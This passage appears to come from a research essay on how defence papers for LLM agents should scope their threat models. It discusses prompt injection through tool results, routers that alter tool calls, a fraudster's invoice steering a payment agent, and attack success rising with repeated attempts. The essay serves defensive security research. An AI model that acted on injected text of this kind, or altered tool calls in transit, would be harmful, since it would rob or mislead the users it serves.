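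They also say that researchers should attack a defence only within its stated threat model. If a paper claims that its defence resists changes to an image up to a certain size, an attack that makes larger changes is useful to know about but doesn't break the defence.

This rule gives authors an obvious way to protect their results. If their defence fails against attacks through a router, they can state that they assume the router is honest, which puts all such attacks out of scope. The paper would be precise and its claim might be true, but a customer who uses a router could still be robbed.

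*AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against injections in tool results. It assumes that the attacker can't change the user's request, the system prompt or the model's weights. It also excludes cases where the user has authorised the agent to take a critical detail of an action from text that an attacker can edit. That is reasonable for a defence that looks for signs of an outsider steering the agent, because an attacker doesn't need to steer an agent that is already following the file or email on the user's instructions. But the exclusion matters for the workshop's bookkeeper, who asks the agent to pay whatever invoices arrive, because a fraudster's invoice could fall under it.

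Carlini and colleagues' checklist requires that a defence meant for security "realistically models some adversary", so the author has to justify the choice of attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* says the best papers draw their attackers from real attacks on real systems. For example, spammers misspelled words to get past filters, so researchers built a filter that could cope with misspellings. The paper also rejects some attackers that researchers had imagined. A driver who wants to fool a traffic camera has little reason to compute a subtle change to a number plate when a retractable cover would do.

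By this standard, Fu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues had good reason to assume an honest provider in their studies of routers, since researchers had caught routers, but not providers, altering tool calls. Leaving the router out of tests of a coding agent's permission modes is harder to justify, since many programmers connect through one. Fu and colleagues point out that existing client-side safeguards all assume the reply arrives as the provider sent it.

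Authors also disagree about what the attacker should know. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the attacker doesn't know which defence the agent runs and sees only which attempts succeed. *AutoDojo* argues this is realistic because a fraudster can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that failed. Carlini and colleagues say there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Their objection has less force here because AutoDojo's attacker revises the text according to what works, and so can adapt to a defence without knowing which one it is. But a defence that many companies install won't stay secret, so a test that assumes secrecy may soon be out of date.

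Evidence from deployment can also arrive late. Until Liu and colleagues published their tests of 428 routers in April 2026, an author could have left routers out of a threat model for lack of evidence against them. The case for excluding an attacker is much stronger if someone has looked for that attacker and found nothing than if nobody has looked. Researchers have only just started looking for providers that alter replies.

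### What a defence paper should state

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist mechanically, and theirs was written for image classifiers. For LLM agents, a paper that proposes a defence should state at least:

1. Which parts of the agent the attacker can read and which they can change, and whether the paper trusts the user, developer, tool makers, router and provider.
2. What the attacker wants, and what counts as success.
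3. Whether the attacker knows the defence, how many attempts they get and what they see after each one. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in which the attack success rate was 4.7% after one attempt and 63.0% after a hundred.
4. What evidence from real deployments supports this choice of attacker, including whether anyone has looked for the attackers it leaves out. A paper that studies the worst case instead should say so.
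5. Where the defence runs, and who could switch it off.
6. A separate success rate for each attacker position, with the number of tests and the language model used. Any average needs its weights.
7. How much of the user's work the agent completes with the defence on, both with and without an attack.
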